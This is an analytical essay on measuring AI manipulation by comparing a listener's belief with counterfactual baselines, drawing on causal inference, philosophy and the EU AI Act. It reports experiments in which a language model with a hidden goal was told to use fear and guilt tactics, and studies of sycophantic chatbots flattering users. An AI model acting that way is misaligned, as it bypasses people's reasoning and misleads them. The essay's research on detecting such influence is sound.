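# Whether a superhuman predictor can reliably compute what a listener would otherwise have believed

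## What the evaluator has to compute

Manipulation is influence over what a person believes or does that in some way bypasses that person's own reasoning. Scholars have no agreed definition. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) acknowledges this and proposes a working one, influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The question has become practical because people now take advice about money, health and politics from AI systems, and developers and regulators need a way to tell when that advice is manipulative.

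One way to judge an AI system's message is to compare what a person believes after receiving it with what the same person would have believed without it, or under some other alternative. Here the AI system is the speaker and the person is the listener. The evaluator is the system that estimates the listener's beliefs, and it may be a separate program or the speaker itself. It has to work out what the listener would otherwise have believed, because the listener never came to hold that belief. An obvious candidate for the evaluator is a superhuman predictor, an AI that forecasts people's beliefs and behavior better than any human can. Whether even that would be good enough depends on exactly what it has to compute.

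### Aims and effects

An aim-based definition of manipulation depends on what the speaker is trying to do. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) quotes a well-known example from the philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors: "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. An effect-based definition depends on what happens to the listener. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines the related concept of deception this way, setting intentions aside and counting an AI system as deceptive if its signals lead the receiver to form incorrect beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. Under an effect-based definition, a speaker that schemes but convinces nobody has done nothing wrong, while one with no scheme has done wrong if its habits of phrasing happen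 to leave people badly misled. An aim-based definition reverses both judgments.

Judging an AI system by its effects is appealing partly because its aims are hard to determine. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort the ingredients of existing definitions of manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They credit a system with intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective. The formal tests of intent they review mostly need the system's utility function and its model of the world, which are implicit in a language model and hard to extract. Effects, at least, are observable, and researchers can question the people affected.

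An effect-based definition misses some distinctions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a purely behavioral definition can be useful for classifying risks but is too coarse to establish whether a model chose an output because of its expected effect. Good teaching also changes beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues separate manipulation from rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons. Rational persuasion can change a listener's beliefs as much as manipulation can. So besides the size of the change, an effect-based definition needs a defensible point of comparison and usually a further condition, such as harm or a false belief.

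*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a Google DeepMind experiment that aims and effects can differ. The researchers asked 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India to form a view on a policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read slanted information cards. The rest talked to a model with a hidden goal, and for half of those the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, this instruction raised the share of model replies containing such a tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. Counting tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring effects, at least in that setting.

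### An effect-based test in force

The European Union's AI Act already contains an effect-based test. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting how a person or group behaves. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause them to take one "that they would not have otherwise taken". It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as it stands after the July 2026 amendments, which added two bans on sexual imagery and left this wording unchanged. The manipulation ban has applied since February 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced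 any enforcement action a year later.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treats intent to distort behavior as sufficient but unnecessary, because the ban covers systems with either that objective or that effect. For example, a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits might instead push some users into exercising without rest or water. It can fall under the ban even though its provider did not intend this.

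The Act's test concerns a person's decision, not purely their beliefs, and it also requires one of the listed techniques and serious harm. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticized an earlier draft for focusing on behavior, because a system could distort someone's preferences now and the harmful act might follow only much later. Beliefs matter indirectly, since the guidelines treat interference with "opinion- and belief-formation" as one way of impairing a decision.

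The Act leaves the meaning of "otherwise" open. The guidelines explain it in two ways without noting the difference. For manipulative techniques, they consider what people would have done had the system not used the technique on them, so the rest of the conversation could still have happened. Their discussion of deceptive chatbots instead uses a comparison with people who never had the interaction, or never saw the deceptive content. The two comparisons could easily give different answers for someone who learned a lot from a chatbot and also fell for one of its tricks.

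### The belief shift

A small invented case makes the problem concrete. A homeowner asks an AI system whether a heat pump would cut her energy bills. The system replies, and she ends up 80% confident that it would. Write B for a degree of belief between 0 and 1, i for the listener, m for the message she received and b for the baseline, the alternative situation chosen for comparison. The effect of the message on her belief is then

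B_i(m) − B_i(b)

This difference is the belief shift. The term on the left is her actual belief, 0.80. The term on the right is her counterfactual belief, the one she would have held under the baseline. Suppose that an all-knowing observer could fill it in for three different baselines:

| Baseline | Counterfactual belief | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Silence: the system gives no answer | 0.50 | +0.30 |
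| Her own search: she looks the matter up herself | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Full information: she knows and understands all the relevant facts | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The message and the woman are the same in every row. The system moved her a long way from what she would have believed if it had said nothing. But it left her slightly more doubtful than she would have been with full information, so a critic might complain that it undersold the heat pump. The formula doesn't specify which baseline to use, and each one requires the evaluator to model something different about her.

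The choice carries over to decisions. Say she signs an installation contract whenever her confidence reaches 0.70. Left to silence or to her own search she would not have signed, so the message produced a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Had she been fully informed she would have signed anyway. (None of this would breach the AI Act by itself, since there is no forbidden technique here and no harm.)

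What the listener thought before the conversation is a bad baseline for judging its effect, even though we can measure it by asking her. Carroll and colleagues explain that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many of these changes are good. If a painful gas bill had arrived that same afternoon, it would have caused some of the change in her views since the morning. Carroll and colleagues point instead to attempts to estimate people's "natural shifts", the changes that would have occurred without the system, but these are also counterfactual.

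The Google DeepMind experiment shows how much the choice of comparison can affect a model's measured influence. In the health task, people who talked to the model when it had not been explicitly told to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who only read the cards. The cards, which Akbulut and colleagues had presented as reviews from a focus group, turned out to be unusually persuasive, which may partly explain the result. Less persuasive cards could have made the same model look more influential.

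### What "reliably" has to mean

It is easy to build an evaluator that always produces a number, but the number can support an accusation or an acquittal only if its error is small, the evaluator can estimate roughly how large that error is, and the verdict would be the same for every value within that margin.

How accurate the evaluator must be depends on the rule it applies. Under a rule that flags any shift above 0.10 relative to the listener's own search, the homeowner's message should be flagged, because her true shift is 0.15. An evaluator that estimates her counterfactual belief at 0.68 instead of 0.65 gets a shift of 0.12 and still flags the message, but one that estimates it at 0.72 gets 0.08 and clears it. Under the full-information baseline, where the true shift is −0.05, an error of 0.06 is enough to reverse the direction. A low average error across many listeners doesn't ensure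 accuracy for each of them, because errors in opposite directions cancel. An evaluator that guesses 0.20 too high for half the listeners and 0.20 too low for the rest has an average error of zero, even though all its estimates are wrong.

An evaluator knows its error if it can attach an accurate range to each estimate. Two evaluators might both estimate 0.65 for the homeowner, one with a margin of ±0.03 and the other ±0.25. The first evaluator's range puts the shift between 0.12 and 0.18, and the message is flagged at every value in between. The second's puts the shift between −0.10 and +0.40, so that evaluator can't tell whether to flag the message, even if it reports its uncertainty honestly.

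One statistical method for producing such ranges is conformal inference, which Wu and Wang (2026) review in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*. It yields an interval that should contain a person's individual effect with a chosen probability. When one of the two outcomes is already known, as the homeowner's 0.80 is, only the missing one needs an interval, and the interval for the effect follows by subtraction. An evaluator that screens a message before the speaker sends it knows neither outcome, so it has to bound both, and a 90% guarantee for the shift then takes a 95% interval for each belief. Wu and Wang describe the resulting intervals as "often wide", so they may be too wide to show whether a shift crosses the rule's threshold of 0.10.

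### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into a hierarchy of three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Data that answer a question at one level may not be enough to answer questions at the levels above it. Wu and Wang write the levels in symbols, using Y for an outcome (here, confidence in heat pumps) and A for a treatment (here, the message or its absence).

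Association concerns P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y among people with features X. Homeowners who have discussed heat pumps with an AI system may be more confident in heat pumps than other homeowners. The system may have caused this difference, or people who already like heat pumps may be more likely to ask about them.

Intervention concerns what happens if we act, written P(Y | do(A = a), X), where "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing who got it. A researcher could take a thousand homeowners, decide by coin toss who receives the message, and compare the two groups. The difference between the groups' mean beliefs estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference the message makes across all the homeowners. The Google DeepMind study belongs at this level because it randomly assigned people to the model or the cards and compared how often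 people in each group changed their minds. That comparison cannot show which participants would have changed their minds anyway.

Counterfactuals, the third level, concern what would have happened to a particular person. They take the form P(Y(a) | A = a′, Y(a′)), the outcome under treatment a for someone who in fact received a′ and responded as she did. The homeowner received the message and ended at 0.80, and the evaluator has to compute what she would have believed had the system given her no answer. Some population statistics are also counterfactual. Wu and Wang give the example of the persuasion rate, the share of people who respond positively to a message among those who would have responded negatively without it. This rate depends on how each person's response with the message relates to their response without it, but a randomized experiment records only one of the two.

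Pearl's own recipe for such questions has three steps, and the case of the homeowner shows what they involve:

1. *Abduction.* Use everything known about her, including the fact that this message took her to 0.80, to infer the hidden particulars that make her respond as she does, such as how far she trusts the system or what a neighbor has told her about his heating.
2. *Action.* Change the model of the situation in one place, replacing the message with the baseline.
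3. *Prediction.* Run the altered model forward with the same hidden particulars and read off her belief.

Abduction distinguishes this task from ordinary forecasting. A forecaster predicts what people like the listener tend to believe when the speaker says nothing, which is a second-level question no matter how narrowly we define "people like her". The evaluator also has to use her actual response as evidence about her in particular. This requires a correct model of how messages produce beliefs and a way to infer the hidden facts about her from that evidence. Wu and Wang warn that these two requirements may limit where the procedure applies.

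Regulators can sometimes act without knowing what a specific person would otherwise have decided. Under the Commission's guidelines, an authority normally considers an "average" individual within the targeted group, and it needs only a plausible causal link between the technique and an effect that is likely to occur. A good randomized experiment could supply much of that evidence. The guidelines make an exception when the average individual is hard to use as a yardstick, and their leading example is "very tailored or 'personalised' manipulation". In such cases an authority may examine the effect on specific people. An AI system that adapts each reply to the person it is talking to is a natural candidate for that exception, and what that person would otherwise have decided is a third-level question.

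## What each baseline demands of a model of the listener

"Otherwise" can mean at least seven things in the homeowner's case. It can refer to what she believed before the conversation, or to what she would have believed if the system had said nothing, if she had used another source, if the system had sent a neutral message, if she had known all the facts, if she had thought about the matter for years, or if the system had told her openly how it expected to change her mind. These baselines run roughly from easy to hard. Researchers could create and measure only some of these situations, and nobody can check the evaluator's estimates for the rest. Some of the descriptions also don't pick out a single belief, in which case even a perfect predictor has no correct answer to find.

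| Baseline | What the evaluator must know | Can an experiment produce it? | Does it pick out one belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the conversation | Her answer to a question, asked in time | Yes | Yes |
| Silence | What she would have read, whom she would have asked, and when | In a simplified form | Only after someone fixes the date and the kind of silence |
| The source she would have used | Which source, and what she would have taken from it | Yes, if the researcher assigns the source | Yes for an assigned source |
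| Neutral or random message | Her reaction to a text she never saw | Yes | One for each candidate message |
| Full information | All the relevant facts, and how she would absorb them | Only in part | Often not |
| Long reflection | How years of thought would change her | No | Often not |
| Full disclosure | Her reaction to a forecast about herself | Yes, with one forecast per person | One, several or none |

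### The belief she started with

This baseline is easy to measure, but as the gas bill example showed, it counts changes that had other causes as the system's influence. It also misses influence that keeps a belief from changing. Suppose she starts at 0.50 and her own search would have taken her to 0.65, but the system persuades her that looking into heat pumps any further would waste her time. She stays at 0.50, so a before-and-after comparison shows no influence.

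In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) consider this baseline for the algorithms that choose which posts or videos people see, and call it "very crude". A system that blindly minimized departures from people's initial preferences would act to keep those preferences from changing. An adviser trained the same way would avoid telling the homeowner anything she didn't already believe.

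### Silence

Silence sounds as if it leaves nothing to model. But the homeowner would have gone on with her life after the system failed to answer, and her belief a week later depends on what she did with the week. She might have dropped the subject. She might have searched the web that evening, or asked the neighbor whose heat pump broke down in January. The evaluator needs the probability of each course and the belief she would have reached at the end of it. Suppose it knows all of these exactly:

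| What she does in the week | Probability | Belief at the end | Shift, given her actual 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the subject | 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| Searches the web | 0.3 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Asks the neighbor | 0.2 | 0.20 | +0.60 |

Her expected belief is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.485, which gives a shift of about +0.32. That is a sensible figure for a thousand homeowners like her, and a regulator who falls back on the average listener may need nothing more. But she would not have believed 0.485 on any of the three courses. Under a rule that flags shifts above 0.40, the message breaks the rule only if she would have spoken to the neighbor, so the verdict could depend on chance, such as whether he was in his front garden.

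The baseline also depends on the time at which the evaluator estimates the listener's belief. The earlier figure of 0.50 for silence is right if that time is when the reply would have arrived. The later the time, the more articles and conversations the evaluator has to predict. It also has to use the same time for both terms of the belief shift, since the effect of the actual message may fade over time.

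The kind of silence also matters, because the system might show an error, refuse to answer, or not exist. She might conclude from a refusal that heat pumps are controversial. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes a medical version of this problem. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, compared its users with people on a waiting list. Critics objected that knowing you are waiting for treatment may make symptoms worse, which would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

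If the system had never existed, far more would be different than the absence of one reply. The homeowner might have kept up the habit of asking friends. Her friends would have behaved differently too. Tappin remarks that once everybody uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy with their own chatbot.

Experimenters usually avoid these difficulties by prescribing what the comparison group does. In one experiment that Tappin discusses, participants spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. The conversations with GPT-3 and with the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not. Watching YouTube and sitting quietly could each count as the "silence" condition, but neither is necessarily what a given participant would have done at home. An evaluator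 that predicted the experiment's results perfectly would therefore still have to work out what the homeowner would have done that week.

### The source she would have used instead

Tappin argues that no comparison is inherently more correct than another, and that the correct one depends on the purpose. To learn how chatbots affect people and society, we should compare them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing. For the homeowner, this means finding out which source the system displaced and what she would have concluded from that source.

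When a researcher assigns the source, the comparison is easy to run. In two experiments that Tappin cites, people explored US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, explored them with an ordinary internet search, or did neither. Both exploring groups ended up with more accurate views than the group that did nothing, and the researchers found no detectable difference in accuracy between them. A later UK study found the same pattern with more topics and newer chatbots. The chatbot's measured effect therefore depended on the baseline. Results are mixed when chatbots are compared with material written by scientific experts, and in some cases the chatbot left people less accurate.

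If the source is assigned, the evaluator doesn't have to predict which source the listener would have chosen. That prediction is the hard part of the job, and getting it wrong can change the verdict. Tappin's main example is a study in *Science* which concluded that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, is harmful. The study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one of its experiments, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user as in the wrong. Someone who wants to talk about a quarrel is more likely to go to a spouse or a friend, who may well take their side more readily than strangers on Reddit would. Tappin doesn't claim that friends flatter more than chatbots, only that we can't tell from this study.

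There is little evidence about what people would have done instead of asking a chatbot. Browsing records miss conversations in person, and surveys depend on memory and stated intentions. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people stop using the service for a while. These could show that, say, 40% of people in the homeowner's position would have searched the web, but not whether she would have.

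The displaced source may also share the speaker's faults. Web searches now often return an AI summary above the links, and people click through to the original pages less when they see one. If the same company's model wrote both the summary and the reply, the homeowner's own search would have given her the same slant, and the belief shift would be close to zero. For a similar reason, a political chatbot would pass this test if it misled people no more than the average campaign advertisement does. Tappin says that this kind of comparison doesn't exonerate chatbots, and "she would have been misled anyway" is a poor defense against a charge of manipulation. The displaced source is a good baseline for measuring what a technology adds to the world, but a weaker one for judging how a speaker treated a listener.

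### A neutral or random message

Another baseline keeps the conversation but replaces the message with a different one. The evaluator then has to predict the homeowner's reaction to a text she never saw, rather than guess how she would have spent her week. Researchers can check such predictions by randomly assigning people to different texts. This baseline is also the closest to the comparison that the European Commission's guidelines use for manipulative techniques.

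It is hard to decide what counts as neutral. A reply that lists three advantages and three drawbacks of heat pumps implies that the evidence is balanced, which is misleading if it is lopsided. A reply that appeals to fear may also contain a fact that sounds frightening, and it takes judgment to remove the appeal but keep the fact. The slanted cards in the Google DeepMind experiment show how persuasive a comparison text can be.

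Picking the alternative at random avoids the judgment. Carroll and colleagues define people's "natural" preference shifts as those that would occur if a recommender showed them random items, which removes the recommender's control over what they see. They tested this idea only on simulated users. They treat a large departure from these shifts as a reason to investigate, not as necessarily wrong, and accept that the method will sometimes penalize a harmless system.

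Their idea is harder to apply to conversation. A recommender can draw random items from a catalog, but a random string of words doesn't answer a question about heat pumps. The evaluator could instead draw from replies a language model could plausibly have given, but the baseline would then reflect that model's leanings. It would also contain many beliefs. If five sampled replies would have left the homeowner at 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78, her actual 0.80 is 0.15 above their mean but only 0.02 above the highest. The message looks much more influential by the first comparison than by the second.

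### Full information

Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal for recommenders based on a user who can access and process all the content, much like the fully informed homeowner. They call it impractical because "we can never get data from such hypothetical users", and approximate it with random recommendations.

Researchers can at least make people better informed. In the deliberative polls devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them and questions experts, and the organizers compare opinions before and after. An evaluator could test its predictions against such changes in opinion. Success would show that it can predict the effect of a weekend's briefing, but not that it can predict what people would believe if they knew everything.

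For some questions, predicting what a listener would believe with full information takes almost no knowledge of the listener. Whatever their temperament, anyone who knew and understood everything relevant would know whether a heat pump would have cut a homeowner's bills last winter, so the predictor mostly needs to know about heat pumps. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out and disputes an argument by the philosopher David Enoch, who compares this kind of idealizing to making sure that a watch has charged batteries. We check the batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the informed homeowner's belief matters only as an indicator of the facts, the evaluator could leave her out and check whether the message was accurate.

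The listener matters again when a question depends partly on her own experience and values, such as whether cheaper heating would be worth a month of builders in the house, or when the facts leave room for reasonable people to disagree. Philosophers have studied such cases for decades, because full-information accounts of well-being hold that what is good for a person is roughly what she would want if she knew all about her options. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton defended influential versions. The objections to these accounts concern wants, but two also apply to beliefs.

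### The order in which facts arrive

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that such accounts are unworkable. In one of his examples, a person who wants to compare all her possible first kisses would have to know what each would be like. But after the first one, she can no longer experience another as somebody who has never kissed anyone, so what she learns from each depends on which came before.

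In *Against Utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of options for an idealized judge of possible lives. The judge might live the lives one after another, in which case each life changes how it experiences the next. Alternatively, it might forget each life before beginning another, but then its verdicts at different times may conflict, and something has to combine them.

Plain factual beliefs can also depend on the order in which someone learns the facts. Suppose the homeowner starts at 0.50 and only two facts matter. Her house is well insulated, which favors the heat pump, and her electricity is expensive, which counts against it. Learning about the insulation closes 80% of the gap between her current belief and certainty. Learning about the price lowers her current belief by a fifth.

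| Order | After the first fact | After both facts | Shift, given her actual 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation, then price | 0.90 | 0.72 | +0.08 |
| Price, then insulation | 0.40 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

She has the same information at the end of each row, yet the system oversold the heat pump by one standard and undersold it by the other. In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn used rules of this form to explain why people often give extra weight to what they heard last.

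The order of the evidence would not matter to a listener who followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. For each piece of evidence, the rule multiplies the odds by a number that expresses the evidence's strength, and the product is the same in any order. If the insulation multiplies her odds by 9 and the electricity price multiplies them by 2/3, odds of 1 to 1 become 6 to 1 in either order, a probability of about 0.86. An evaluator could therefore get a unique answer by assuming that the informed homeowner reasons like an ideal statistician. But the real homeowner doesn't, so the evaluator would be computing the beliefs of a different listener.

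### Which idealized self

Connie Rosati pressed this worry in her 1995 article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin's (1995) review of the article illustrates her point with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that the actual person has to care what such an adviser wants for her.

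Information may also fail to settle what an idealized self concludes. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines a fully informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. Another self with the same facts could presumably have stayed as he was. Shemmer adds that if a theory defines the right answer as the output of a procedure, the procedure has to produce a determinate answer, because otherwise the right answer is left undefined. This requirement applies to any baseline of this type.

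Defenders of full-information accounts have several replies. Norlin points out that Rosati finds serious problems in imagining such an adviser but doesn't prove that one is impossible. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, treats a person's ideals as part of her motivations, which ties the informed self more closely to the person she hopes to be. According to Gwern, Beaulieu also argues that a mind with enough memory could appreciate conflicting points of view, and another defender, Anton Tupa, argues that a judge can assess a life from facts about it without taking up the perspective of the person living it. If Tupa is right, the problem of the first kisses largely disappears, but the answer in the heat pump case would still depend on the order of the two facts.

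Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts remained the most plausible theories of well-being available, though he did not claim to have answered every objection, including his own. He compares idealizing to a careful ice cream tasting, in which tasters cleanse their palates and the organizers vary the order of the flavors. An evaluator could do the same by simulating the homeowner under both orders and averaging the results. The average of 0.72 and 0.88 is 0.80, which is what she believes now, so the evaluator would clear the message. But she would not have believed 0.80 under either order, and nothing about her determines that the two orders should count equally.

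A more modest reply lowers the standard. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, calls the version with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability "extreme (and untenable)". He defends preferences based on accurate information and considered judgment, and lets the amount of information required vary with the person and the choice. Where people's choices depend on how the options are presented, he accepts a range instead of a single value. One approach he draws on treats one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available.

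This reply suits the evaluator well. If the homeowner's informed belief lies somewhere between 0.72 and 0.88, the evaluator gives no verdict on a message that leaves her at 0.80, but a message that leaves her at 0.97 has oversold the heat pump under either order. But somebody has to decide which facts she needs, and if a heat pump manufacturer draws up the list, the range may be skewed upward in its favor.

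### Long reflection

Reflection changes the person as well as what she knows. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He used "spread" for cases in which extrapolating someone this way could lead to several outcomes, each with a real chance. Spread can arise from true randomness, fixed but unknown facts, or calculations too long to carry out.

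A superhuman predictor would have more facts and could finish longer calculations, so it would shrink the spread caused by missing facts and unfinished calculations. It would not remove true randomness, or disagreement that comes from an incomplete description of the reflection. If nobody has said whether the homeowner thinks alone or with friends, or whether she starts from her budget or from the climate, more computing power would only give a more precise answer for each version, and someone would still have to choose between them.

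Yudkowsky answered that the AI should act where the extrapolations agree, and that people's extrapolated wishes should govern how the extrapolation works. This makes the procedure depend partly on its own result. *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the main problems for the view that you should value what an idealized version of you would value. Its author had held something like that view as a best guess, but the essay concludes that the view is ill-suited to supplying a privileged and authoritative standard, especially without strong empirical assumptions.

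No experiment can produce long reflection. Researchers can give people a week with a question and see whether they change their minds, but over ten years heat pumps, energy prices and the homeowner's family would all change too. The evaluator would have to predict what she would believe after thinking for a decade while everything else stayed the same. Its answer might be correct, but nobody could check it by observing a real person.

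### Full disclosure

Carroll and colleagues list covertness as one of four ingredients of manipulation and describe it as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her. They note that someone who is unaware can't consent to the influence and may fail to resist it. Asking her afterward whether she noticed is unreliable, because people misunderstand how these systems work and the question itself can prompt a yes. Disclosure offers another test, in which the evaluator predicts what she would believe if the speaker sent the same message but also explained how it expected the message to affect her.

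The explanation may change the very belief that it describes. Write f(p) for the belief the homeowner forms when the system announces that she will end up believing p. Suppose that she resists being predicted, and that

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If the system announces 0.50, she ends at 0.60. If it anticipates this and announces 0.60 instead, she ends at 0.54. An announcement p comes true only if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. This value is called a fixed point because the function returns it unchanged.

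Social scientists met this problem in public forecasting. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954), Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an accurate forecast when voters would react to it. In the same year, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the corresponding question about economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They showed that if an accurate private forecast is possible, an accurate public one generally exists too, provided that the outcome stays within limits and responds continuously to the forecast. The proof is short in the homeowner's case. The difference f(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because beliefs only range from 0 to 1. If her reaction has no jumps, the difference must therefore be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and announcing that p would be accurate.

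If the listener's belief jumps as the announced prediction changes, there may be no true prediction to announce, however much the evaluator knows about her. Suppose she believes 0.3 whenever the system announces a predicted belief of 0.5 or more, and 0.7 whenever it announces less. Announcing 0.7 leaves her at 0.3, and announcing 0.3 leaves her at 0.7. Every other number fails too, since 0.3 and 0.7 are the only beliefs she ever forms. With a compliant listener, the difficulty is that more than one announcement would come true. If she believes 0.8 after any announcement of 0.5 or more and 0.2 after any lower one, both 0.8 and 0.2 would come true. If she believes whatever the system predicts, every announcement would come true.

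Forecasts about crowds are safer than forecasts about one person, because individual jumps can average out. For example, many contrary homeowners might each drop from 0.7 to 0.3 when a public forecast p of their average belief passes a personal threshold, with the thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average belief is then 0.7 − 0.4p, so a forecast of 0.5 comes true, although half of them believe 0.3 and half believe 0.7.

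None of this affects a prediction that the listener never learns. If the evaluator keeps p to itself, p does not influence her belief, and the correct prediction is whatever she ends up believing. The evaluator can therefore estimate her belief under silence without paradox, even if she would have defied any announcement. Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that secrecy is not always enough, because a person determined to prove the predictor wrong might work out the hidden prediction from the same evidence and then do the opposite.

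In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument. The predictor has to calculate what the defiant person will conclude and do, while she has to calculate what the predictor will conclude. For any given predictor, there might be a person with enough time to outthink it, and for any given person, there might be a predictor with enough time to predict her. But Scriven needs both to have enough time in the same contest, and that doesn't follow. A homeowner who wants advice about heating isn't trying to outthink the predictor, and she would lose to a much faster machine if she tried. A listener with an equally capable AI of her own would be closer to Scriven's case.

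Disclosure can also avoid the paradox if the speaker only has to report what it originally expected. Suppose it predicted that the plain message, without any disclosure, would leave her at 0.80, and it now tells her this. She ends at 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.42 with the smooth reaction and at 0.3 with the jump. Either way, there is one definite belief to compare with her actual 0.80. The announced figure is an honest account of the speaker's plan, although it doesn't describe what she believes after hearing it. If a rule instead requires the forecast to remain true after disclosure, the forecast must be 0.5625 for the smooth reaction, and no forecast satisfies the rule for the jump. For the smooth reaction, the belief shift is +0.38 under the first rule and about +0.24 under the second, so a regulator who wanted a disclosure test would have to say which rule applies.

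Shemmer's work on well-being leads to a similar loop. In what he calls the "Disclosure Advice Model", a fully informed version of a person decides what to want for her actual self, assuming her actual self will learn what that is. He concludes that the informed self should want only what the actual person could rationally come to want on hearing the advice, so the advice depends on how she would react to it.

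Researchers can study such reactions by showing different forecasts to different groups and measuring the average belief at each value of p. Tracing the homeowner's own curve is harder because, after hearing one forecast about herself, she will hear the next already knowing that the system is trying to predict her.

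## How accurately learned simulators predict particular people

For every baseline except the homeowner's starting belief, the evaluator needs a listener model, which predicts what a given person believes or says in a given situation. Researchers can check such a model against answers that people give, though not against a belief the homeowner never held. Several teams have done this with large language models, and their main results seem to conflict.

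### From an interview to a predicted answer

A digital twin is a listener model made by giving a language model rich data about one real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 US adults in four steps:

1. *Collect.* Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life, work, family and opinions. They then answered surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances.
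2. *Withhold.* The researchers removed the answer they wanted to predict from the person's data. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.
3. *Prompt.* They gave a language model the interview transcript, the remaining survey answers or both, and told it to answer up to four new questions as that person would.
4. *Compare.* They checked the prediction against the person's real answer.

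The November 2026 version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for these prompts. Prompting doesn't change the model, so its only information about the person is in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, on some participants' data and answers, then tested it on the other participants. Its training therefore included hundreds of other people's answers to the test questions, an advantage the prompted twins lacked.

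### Two yardsticks

An accuracy of 70% could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the questions are. On the 150 General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues scored, random guessing gets 35% right. Predicting the most common answer for everyone gets 59.3% right, without distinguishing between people. A second benchmark is retest agreement, or how consistently people answer the same questions. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers.

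Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by retest agreement. This can make a weak twin look accurate, because always guessing the most common answer already scores 75% on this measure. The last column below instead gives each method's gain in accuracy over that guess, as a share of the gain needed to match retest agreement.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
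|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, interview and survey | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Knowing people's age, sex, race and politics makes predictions almost no more accurate than guessing the most common answer, but knowing what they say about themselves helps a lot. The same fine-tuning with demographics alone reached only 62.2%, so most of the fine-tuned model's improvement over that guess came from the interviews and surveys. A conventional statistical model using survey answers and demographics reached 72.6%, about the same as the best prompted twin, but it needed about 840 other people's answers to each question.

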